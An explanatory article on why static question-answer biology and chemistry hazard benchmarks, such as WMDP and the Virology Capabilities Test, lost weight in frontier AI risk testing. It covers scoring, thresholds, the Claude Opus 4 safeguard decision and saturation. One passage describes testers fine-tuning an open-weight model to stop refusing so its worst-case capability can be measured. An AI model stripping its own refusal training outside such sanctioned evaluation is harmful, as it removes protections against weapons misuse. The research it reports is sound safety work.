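# Why static question-answer benchmarks lost standing in frontier risk testing

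## What static hazard tests are and how they are scored

Static hazard tests are fixed sets of questions that developers and outside researchers use to estimate whether an AI model could help someone cause mass harm. The model answers each question once, with no tools and no environment to act in, and a grader marks the reply against an answer key or a rubric. Most of the questions concern biology, chemistry or computer security. Developers run the tests on frontier models, the most capable of their day, and publish the results in a system card, the report on safety tests that accompanies a model's release.

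In 2024 these scores were a main source of evidence on misuse, but by late 2026 they carried less weight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four question-and-answer tests of practical biology, and the company is considering retiring two that it suspects are saturated. A test is saturated when every model passes it, so it can no longer distinguish between models, or between safe and dangerous ones.

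### Capability, safeguards, agents and uplift

A capability test measures what a model knows or can do, regardless of what it is willing to say. A safeguard test measures whether a model declines harmful requests or handles them safely. Both can be static, but they reward opposite behaviour. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard test of 542 biology prompts. A model scores well by declining 398 of them and answering the other 144, which cover harmless biology that an overcautious model might refuse.

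A model that refuses a question on a capability test loses marks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused them. They then trained a copy to stop refusing and gave it biology practice and a web browser. That copy passed the expert baseline, the score human specialists achieve on the same questions. The original zero resulted from the model's safety training and did not measure its knowledge. Testers usually get round this problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it decline harmful requests, or by reporting a refusal-adjusted score, which either counts refusals as correct or leaves them out.

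In agentic tests, the model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code, search or a simulated network, instead of answering questions. In one of Wallace and colleagues' cybersecurity tests, for example, it has to move from machine to machine through an imitation of an online retailer's systems.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. Uplift studies measure it by comparing people who have a model with people who do not. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices problems that took up to 13 hours. Some participants could consult several leading models, while the others had only the web, with AI search summaries switched off. Many of the problems came directly from static tests, so the type of test depends on who answers the questions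 and with what help, not on how the questions are worded.

### Three publicly described tests

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies' biological risk testing. The publicly described tests that appeared most often were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, appeared in March 2024. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) originally described 4,157 multiple-choice questions, but its later conference version has 3,668, the set testers now use. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models withhold knowledge, counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry in this set.

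Each question has four options and one right answer. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, starting from threat models, which set out the steps an attacker would have to take. The biology steps ran from planning through design and construction to testing, and the cybersecurity steps from scouting a target to keeping control of a compromised machine. The writers then composed questions that an attacker might face along the way. A public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the writers kept to knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous material. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed any that a reviewer flagged as sensitive. The set cost more than $200,000, or roughly $50 a question.

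WMDP measures hazardous knowledge indirectly, which raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is used to judge. Li and colleagues ran one check on this, using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested two open models, small by present standards, and both scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, before and after a procedure that removed much of their hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on more dangerous questions of the same form, but it doesn't show whether either set tracks the ability to make a weapon.

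Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in order. In risk-assessment terms, they offered WMDP for rule-out (showing that a danger is absent), not for rule-in (showing that it is present). They also wanted to give researchers a way to measure "unlearning", the removal of knowledge from a trained model. Ho and Berg suspect that this second purpose explains why many of the questions read to them like a science quiz.

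The research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, in 2024. It covers general biology laboratory work: recalling the literature, reading figures and tables, searching databases, handling DNA sequences, and planning cloning experiments. FutureHouse wanted to know whether models make useful research assistants, but risk testers also adopted the benchmark, especially the part called ProtocolQA. Each ProtocolQA question presents a published laboratory protocol with an error added and describes the failed experiment that would result. The model must say how to fix the procedure. Ho and Berg doubt that these invented errors resemble the ones people make in the laboratory, and they add that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. OpenAI uses a harder version of ProtocolQA, for which it removed the answer options from 108 of the questions so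 that the model must write a short answer.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) more directly addresses the worry behind hazard testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, assembled 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. Virologists who had doctorates or were well on their way to earning one wrote and reviewed them. Each question describes a detailed laboratory scenario, often with an image, followed by four to ten statements. In this multiple-response format, the model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one.

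SecureBio also gave the questions to 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1%. According to Ho and Berg, they were answering questions in their own sub-areas and had internet access. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, say the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. So the questions are hard, but their format also lowers the score.

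### Private sets

Developers also commission private tests, mainly to avoid contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination is hard to prevent once a test is on the internet.

OpenAI wrote 60 four-option multiple-choice questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They span five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and concentrate on tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that is rarely written down and mostly learned by doing. Answering some of them would require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others should be too hard for anyone who has not tried the procedure. OpenAI calculated the expert baseline of 80% by scoring the experts' most common answer to each question. A single expert would normally score lower, since pooling answers cancels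 out individual mistakes. The 80% is therefore not directly comparable with the virologists' 22.1%, and the test formats also differ.

A second Gryphon set, easily confused with the first, has free-response questions with detailed rubrics. Wallace and colleagues put its expert baseline at roughly 20%. For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 protocols that they had personally used and that are not available online, then wrote three questions on each about what had gone wrong.

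Li and colleagues complained in 2024 that private testing held back research on reducing misuse. Ho and Berg concluded in 2025 that outsiders could say very little about the quality of most unpublished tests.

### From answers to a score

Multiple-choice answers are simple to mark. The *WMDP* page of Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-to-run tests, describes software that tells the model to reply with a single letter, compares the letter with the key, and reports the percentage correct. Li and colleagues instead took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability. Such choices are part of elicitation, the prompts, tools, settings and training that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Written answers are now usually judged by another model with a rubric. These tests are not always strictly static, since Wallace and colleagues ran some of the question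 sets on models with a web browser.

The meaning of a percentage score depends heavily on what blind guessing would earn. On a four-option question, guessing earns 25%. On a multiple-response question with *n* statements, at least one of them true, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible selections and only one earns credit. With four statements there are 15 selections, so a guesser scores about 7%, and with ten there are 1,023, so a guesser scores about 0.1%. The virologists' average on the VCT is lower than the 25% that guessing would earn on WMDP.

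| Test | Questions | Form of answer | Blind guessing earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 3,668 | one of four options | 25% |
| OpenAI's multiple-choice Gryphon set | 60 | one of four options | 25% |
| VCT | 322 | every true statement out of four to ten | about 7% down to 0.1% |
| ProtocolQA, OpenAI's open-ended version | 108 | short written answer | close to 0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | short written answer | close to 0% |

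A standard correction makes scores comparable across tests with different chance levels. If *s* is the score and *c* the chance level, the corrected score is (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for answering everything correctly. A raw score of 40% becomes 20% on four-option questions and 36% on four-statement questions, and hardly changes on ten-statement questions. Zephyr-7B, one of the two models that Li and colleagues tested, scored 65.5% on WMDP's biology questions and 42.9% on its cybersecurity questions. Judging by the raw scores, it appears to have known about two-thirds as much about cybersecurity as about biology. The corrected scores are 54% and 24%, a ratio of less than half.

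The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but much of what models and people know is partial. Four-option questions reward partial knowledge, since anyone who can rule out two options has an even chance of picking the right one. All-or-nothing marking is harsh because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. If a virologist judges each statement correctly nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, they will get 66% of four-statement questions fully right but only 35% of ten-statement ones. By the same arithmetic, an average score of 22.1% implies that people judge about 69% of individual statements correctly if each question has four statements, or 86% if each has ten. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but someone who scores 22% on this test may still have considerable expertise. To offset the harsh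 marking, Zhang and colleagues also reported an edit distance, the number of statements one would have to add to or remove from an answer to make it right.

The number of questions also affects how precise a score is. On the 60-question Gryphon set, a model that scores 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way from sampling alone, so a ten-point gap between two models could easily be luck. With WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the margin is about 3 points.

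### Why the tests spread in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, which tied each company's safeguards to how capable its models had become. Such commitments require frequent measurements, because a developer may want to check several versions of a model before a release. The public announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety, noted that governments, companies and researchers had until then had no good dataset for assessing hazardous knowledge.

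Static tests take experts and money to write, but a computer can then run them without supervision on any number of models and repeat exactly the same questions later. An uplift study requires recruiting and paying participants, and Marshall and colleagues describe such studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted automatically graded question sets as about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They also thought that only this kind of test let readers easily compare results over time and between companies.

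## How a test score became a judgement about danger

A score on a question set indicates danger only if a chain of assumptions holds. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra sets out this chain for biology. It starts with a threat model, here a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks for such people is learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It picks questions that stand in for that bottleneck and compares the model's score with an expert baseline. It uses the baseline to set an indicative threshold, above which it treats a score as a sign of dangerous capability. If the results look bad enough, OpenAI gives the model stronger safeguards.

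Astra took four static tests for this purpose:

| Test | Basis of the threshold | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 36 virologists, about the 80th percentile | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 19 scientists with PhDs, 80th percentile | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Multiple-choice Gryphon set | experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
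| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with PhDs, 80th percentile | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four, but it did so on the Gryphon set only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as having "High" biological capability, and said that laboratory uplift studies might change that conclusion.

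Any link in the chain can fail without affecting the scores. For instance, if the real obstacle for novices is getting hold of materials unnoticed, a model could do very well on all four tests and barely change the risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a reporting standard that covers the whole chain. Under this standard, developers should state the threat model, the results that would rule a capability in or out, how they obtained the human baseline, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. The paper also found that company reports often leave out basic details of method.

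### Where to draw the line

The VCT shows how much discretion developers have in setting a threshold. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic set the threshold at 22.1%, the virologists' average score. OpenAI sets it at 31%, its estimate of the 80th percentile of experts. It got that figure by rounding up 30.8%, the score at the 78th percentile. On 322 questions, Anthropic's threshold is about 71 right answers and OpenAI's is about 100, so a model with 85 would pass the first but not the second.

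If an average virologist can already troubleshoot the experiments that matter, a model that matches one is worrying enough, and the lower threshold is the cautious choice. The higher threshold makes a developer less likely to raise the alarm over a model that is merely good at this kind of question. But both thresholds come from how 36 people did on a test, not from a measurement of how much virology a weapon-maker needs.

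Percentiles are also unreliable when few experts take the test. The 80th percentile is roughly the eighth-best score among 36 people and close to the third-best among the 12 who took TroubleshootingBench, so one or two different recruits could move it by several points. Changing the questions also moves it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, leaves out 172 of the 279 questions in its version of the VCT because they require images, and gives an expert baseline of 21.1% for the rest.

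Some tests have no obvious passing score. Anthropic used a set of "creative biology" questions that had no human baseline, and it admitted that it did not know what the passing score should be. OpenAI says that setting a threshold is "difficult" for three newer tests of biological prediction, in which models work from experimental data. It set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

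A threshold can be impossible to reach. Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 treated a fivefold improvement over the control group as a sign of significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%, as Ho and Berg pointed out. If scores were capped at 100%, which Anthropic did not specify, no result could have reached the threshold.

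By September 2026 the leading models scored well above both 22.1% and 31%, so the choice between the two no longer mattered for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 keeps the 22.1% mark, but describes a score at or above it only as "notable". Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Even so, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons.

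### Rule-out and rule-in

Anthropic designed most of the tests in its 2025 card to rule out dangerous capabilities, so a fail carries more weight than a pass. Rule-in tests, which aim to show that a model has such capabilities, have a higher bar and typically involve trials with people, which makes them much harder to run.

As Li and colleagues argued for WMDP, a low score is more informative than a high one. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably cannot help with it, but a model that passes may or may not be able to.

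Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that dangerous models pass a certain test 98% of the time while harmless ones pass 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 98 of those pass. Of the 900 harmless models, 270 pass and 630 fail. Only 2 of the 632 models that fail are dangerous, or about 0.3%, so a fail nearly rules out danger. Of the 368 that pass, 98 are dangerous, so a pass raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 27%. That is a reason to look closer, but the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

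If the harmless models then improve until 95% of them pass, 98 of the 953 models that pass will be dangerous, so a pass leaves the chance that a model is dangerous at about 10%, where it started. A fail now lowers that chance only to about 4%, and fewer than one model in twenty fails. The questions and the threshold are the same, but the test has lost its value because harmless models have become good at it.

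By the same arithmetic, a pass on a rule-in test would raise the chance of danger from 10% to 80% only if harmless models passed less than 3% of the time. Very few question sets can be that selective when general knowledge of biology is enough to do well on them.

Adding more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem. If 30% of harmless models passed each of three independent tests, passing all three would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 79%. But tests of laboratory troubleshooting require much the same abilities, so a model that passes one is likely to pass the next whether it is dangerous or not. OpenAI's three passes out of four are therefore weaker evidence of danger than they would be if the tests were independent.

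Rule-out has its own weakness because it assumes that dangerous models pass 98% of the time, which is true only if testers draw out a model's full ability. A dangerous model that refuses to answer the questions also fails.

Anthropic set separate thresholds for ruling danger out and ruling it in on its agentic virology tasks. A score below 50% ruled it out, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and anything in between meant more testing was needed. Static tests usually have a single threshold, so developers have no agreed way to describe an inconclusive result.

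### Righetti's case for harder tests

In August 2024 Luca Righetti, who later studied the same problem for the research organisation GovAI, described where this asymmetry would lead. He imagined the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model is dangerous and starts with a hard test of expert knowledge.

His example was a test by the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute. In May 2024 AISI reported that it had asked five publicly available models to write answers to more than 600 private, expert-written questions on chemistry and biology. It compared them with human experts, who had PhDs or relevant work experience and could search the web and take up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts, although in some subject areas only two or three experts had answered the questions. AISI wrote that its work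 gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

Righetti thought that this result could not justify costly steps such as pausing development or withholding a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone with a copy run it). Laboratory work also requires people to adapt written procedures to their own equipment and find out what went wrong. So the company turns to a troubleshooting test like FutureHouse's, on which 2024 models did much worse than researchers with PhDs, and releases the model, believing this is justified. A year later, a new model passes that test too. The objection then is that a layperson would not know what to ask or would lack the manual skill to follow the advice.

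Each time models pass a test, the company introduces a harder one, and passing that is ambiguous too. Righetti warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every dangerous-capability test then available, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on. If a model were dangerous, they might have no test ready that could convince them of it.

Righetti proposed working backwards from a more conclusive test, in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half would have only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a secure laboratory fitted out like one in a garage, and perhaps three months. Harmless models would rarely pass this test, because their users would do no better than the internet group. It would cost far more than any test a company had announced at the time, and it would still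 need thresholds. Righetti asked who counts as a non-expert, which virus they should make, and whether a success rate of 5% would be frightening enough or it would take 50%.

His forecast about the tests was nearly right. By 2025, models had beaten the expert average even on the VCT. He was too pessimistic about the decision-makers in at least one case, because Anthropic did act on ambiguous evidence.

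### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than any of its earlier models had. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, its policy requires the stronger protections unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but could no longer rule this out.

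The static tests contributed little to that judgement. Opus 4 beat the virologists' average on the VCT, but so did Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the lower standard. On 33 questions about biological weapons, written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte, the threshold was to match or beat the experts on 27. Opus 4 did so on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Opus 4 reached the human baseline on three of four LAB-Bench parts and fell well short on the fourth, which tests how well a model reads figures. It would be hard to explain from these results alone why Opus 4 needed new protections and Sonnet 4 did not.

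Other evidence distinguished the two models more clearly. On the two agentic virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the rule-in line, and 0.72, in the middle zone. Biosecurity specialists who questioned it at length saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, although it still made critical errors. In the uplift trial, Opus 4's result fell just inside the range Anthropic had defined as acceptable, which the company judged too close to rule the danger out.

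Anthropic had also partly decided to use the new protections before it had the test results, which then supported that decision. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get the protections even if it had not established a need for them. It wanted to have them working before they became necessary, and to start learning from their faults.

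The protections included separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous material, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic kept the option of removing these protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### What Epoch AI's review concluded

Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked whether evidence of this kind was any good. As far as they could tell, four of the eight developers they reviewed (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no biological risk tests. Meta said it had run some but gave almost no details. The other three had published enough to analyse, though the numbers were small. Automatically graded question sets made up four of ten tests at Anthropic, two of four at OpenAI and four of five at Google DeepMind.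 Only Anthropic had published clear risk thresholds for individual tests.

They considered the VCT substantially more informative than the other two common public tests, LAB-Bench and WMDP. Unlike those tests, its questions cover practical know-how relevant to creating animal pathogens. Because the VCT is so difficult, they gave some weight to models having overtaken experts on it, but they remained wary of inferring uplift from any test in this format. They considered low scores good evidence of minimal added risk, but high scores "highly ambiguous".

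Ho and Berg also asked whether the companies' tests, taken together, addressed the objections of the people most sceptical of AI-enabled bioweapons. These sceptics stress the need for manual skill, which people acquire only by doing experiments, and for access to well-equipped laboratories. Ho and Berg found that existing tests hardly covered either. But they doubted that these objections were decisive, because virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as clearly more important than other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory.

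They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. They also concluded that Anthropic had been largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. The two conclusions are consistent if adding safeguards requires less proof than declaring a model dangerous.

### Precaution on weak evidence

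The argument for a lower standard compares the harm from each kind of mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaving safeguards off a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as putting them on a harmless one, and that the safeguards work. Safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 2%, so a model with a 10% chance would need them before anyone had tested it. Failing the test that 30% of harmless models pass would lower that chance to 0.3% and justify leaving the safeguards off. Failing the test that 95% of harmless models pass would lower it only to 4%, which is still too high. On this view, the purpose of a static test is to show that a model doesn't need safeguards, and a developer that no longer has a test its models can fail should keep the safeguards on.

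Estimates of the harm are large but very uncertain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered AI systems that would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help with planning an attack. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage. His 90% range for the higher probability ran from 0.15% to 13%, so the low end was the same as his central estimate of the risk without such AI. The calculation also starts from the result of a trial with people, so using a VCT score instead would require guessing how many graduates an AI system with that score would help.

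In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME article about the Opus 4 release, Perrigo reported a similar argument from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist. Kaplan said most terrorist methods might kill 10 or 100 people, while COVID had killed millions. He said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but did not claim to know that it was risky.

Critics answer that a large enough imagined harm can justify almost anything, and that the evidence should come first. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that the scientific evidence at the time did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. It calls for analysis of every step from developing a harmful agent to deploying it. The problem remained in January 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) reported that limits in testing and biological data made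 it harder to set credible baselines. Precaution also has drawbacks. Anthropic accepts that its filters will sometimes block legitimate questions and use extra computing power.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides were considering measures of different severity. A filter aimed at a narrow set of topics disrupts little, so a modest chance of danger is enough to justify it. Withholding a model's weights from everyone or halting development is far more disruptive, and an ambiguous pass on a question set is a poor basis for either. Righetti had those stronger measures in mind when he asked for harder tests, whereas Anthropic was deciding about milder ones.

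Ho and Berg noted that developers have an incentive to test too little or to under-report what they find. Perrigo noted that Anthropic's policy is voluntary and that the company judges its own compliance. A rule to apply safeguards when in doubt limits the damage from optimistic testing, but only as long as the company follows it.

Such a rule can also let a provisional judgement stand indefinitely. Sixteen months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic was still treating its newest models as past the threshold without having established that they had crossed it. Its September 2026 card says that once the protections for a threshold are in place, the company may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it.

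## Saturation and the loss of information

Testers use the word saturation for two different problems. In ceiling saturation, the best models all score close to full marks, so a better model can't score much higher. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so even a much stronger successor could add only two points. In threshold saturation, every new model exceeds the threshold a developer set for danger, though its score is still far from full marks. Scores still differ between models, but the developer reaches the same verdict each time.

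Threshold saturation is a fault only if some of the models that pass are harmless. If a test measured exactly the ability that makes a model dangerous, a long run of passes would be alarming, and it would be no reason to retire the test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, for benchmarks in general, scores bunched near the ceiling of a valid test may mean that models have mastered the task. A developer that calls a hazard test saturated therefore also doubts that a pass means danger.

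### VCT scores from 2025 to 2026

The VCT is the clearest case of threshold saturation. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, already matched the median virologist. By May 2025, three Claude models had beaten the experts' average. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored every expert who had taken the test. Of the other models SecureBio had tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that.

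| Model | Date | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | September 2026 | 57.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |

Mythos 5.1 answered about 19 more of the 322 questions correctly than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 had already scored far above both Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, so the verdict stayed the same.

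The table is a poor guide to which model is best. SecureBio and OpenAI treated refusals differently in their Astra figures, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers do not all use the same version of the test. With 322 questions, a score near 55% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way from sampling alone, which is almost as large as the gap between the top and bottom rows. SecureBio gives a margin of only 0.3 points for GPT-5.5, but that appears to cover variation between repeated runs on the same questions and not differences due to which questions the virologists happened to write.

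It is also unclear how much higher VCT scores can go. If specialists would dispute the answer key on a fifth of the questions, the practical ceiling would be nearer 80% than 100%. The lower that ceiling is, the more both kinds of saturation affect the test at once.

Once a model beats every expert who took a test, developers can no longer use human scores to set a higher threshold. They could instead base the threshold on estimated harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated this by multiplying the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from a success. They proposed setting a common threshold according to how much AI adds to that total. They put provisional numbers into the formula for cyberattacks, but judged the evidence for biology too thin to support any figure.

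### What one question can reveal

Item response theory, the statistical method behind admissions exams such as the GRE, shows how a test loses information as the people or models taking it improve. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance. The parameter *a*, called discrimination, sets how steeply the chance rises as ability passes that point. The information that one answer gives about ability is

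I = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes a foregone conclusion. If a model is almost certain to get a question right, watching it do so reveals very little. For a model with an ability of 3 and questions with a discrimination of 1, the figures are:

| Question difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Questions needed to match one of difficulty 3 |
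|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 0.018 | about 14 |
| 0 | 95% | 0.045 | between 5 and 6 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.105 | between 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.197 | a little over 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. For this model, a hundred questions of difficulty 3 would give a standard error of about 0.2. A hundred questions of difficulty −1 would give one of about 0.75, and it would take roughly 1,400 of them to match the precision of the harder set.

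The pattern reverses for a weak model. At an ability of −1, each easy question provides 0.25 of information and each hard one 0.018. Because a question's information depends on the ability of the model answering it, a test that suited the models of 2024 can become less informative for stronger models even if its questions stay the same.

Questions with higher discrimination lose their information faster as models improve. Doubling the discrimination from 1 to 2 raises the information from a well-matched question from 0.25 to 1.0. But once a model's ability is four units above the question's difficulty, the question with a discrimination of 2 provides only 0.0013, about a thirteenth of what a question with a discrimination of 1 does. Guessing also reduces information. If blind guessing earns 25%, the most that a question with a discrimination of 1 can provide falls from 0.25 to about 0.15,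 which is an argument for formats like the VCT's.

Leading models answer slightly more than half of the VCT's questions correctly, close to where P(1 − P) peaks. If the questions were all about equally hard, the test would still be excellent for ranking models. But suppose the danger threshold is an ability of 0 and testers estimate a model's ability at 3, with a standard error of 0.2. The model is then 15 standard errors above the threshold, and a more precise measurement would not change the conclusion that it has crossed it. Testers can use item response theory to detect ceiling saturation and help fix it, but not to determine where on the ability scale danger begins.

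An average near 55% could also come from a mixture of questions that every leading model answers and questions that none can. Neither kind helps to rank the models, and only results for individual questions would reveal the problem. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in biology that is useful both in medicine and in making weapons. To learn what benchmark data can reveal about abilities that AI has gained recently, they used item response theory to find out which tasks still separated models, and a taxonomy to interpret those tasks.

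Researchers found that many of the tasks no longer distinguish between models. Some still do, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that theory links to real-world risk. An overall percentage can hide such gains. Suppose that every recent model answers the same 80 of a test's 100 questions correctly, and that a new model answers 10 of the other 20, up from 5 for its predecessor. The total rises from 85% to 90%, which looks like a small gain, but the new model has doubled its score on the only questions that still distinguish between models.

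The RAND result is a good reason not to conclude from a flat average that models have stopped improving at biology. It is weaker evidence about danger, because the link between the difficult tasks and real-world risk is theoretical. A new model's success on those tasks helps identify where it has improved but does not establish that an attacker would benefit.

Other work confirms that a small share of a benchmark's questions can provide most of its information about a model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, which mostly cover how models behave rather than what they know about weapons. They found three broad abilities behind the answers and built a 25-question test for each. With these 75 questions, less than 2% of the total, they could estimate each ability to within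 about 5% of a standard deviation of the full result. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that choosing each question based on a model's earlier answers gave more valid and less variable results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with a fiftieth of the questions.

These methods have limits that matter for hazard tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their difficulty values come from the models they tested, so testers would have to recalibrate the values for future models. The two-parameter formula also assumes a single underlying ability, but a virology question with a photograph requires both knowledge of viruses and skill at reading images. BenchMIRT, a method developed by the AI research institute Ai2, estimates several abilities at once.

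### Which tests last

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks, taken mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers, to learn how to write a test that stays useful. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the maximum possible. If the scores are close together but still well below the maximum, they call it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.

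The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the two scores are identical, 0.37 when they are one standard error apart, and 0.02 when they are two apart. The researchers classed an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

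The index has two weaknesses. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It also depends heavily on how test size is handled. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, to calculate the standard error. If the five best models score between 52% and 58% on a test of 322 questions, much like recent results on the VCT, the index is 0.88 (high) with the square root and 0.10 (low) with the full number. In their own checks, switching between the two methods barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the headline finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

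They then compared the benchmarks' designs. Those that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that expert involvement delays saturation. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so age may explain part of the difference. One of their examples of an expert-made test that had lasted was ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 99.9% on a later version, ARC-AGI-3, so expert involvement may not delay saturation for long.

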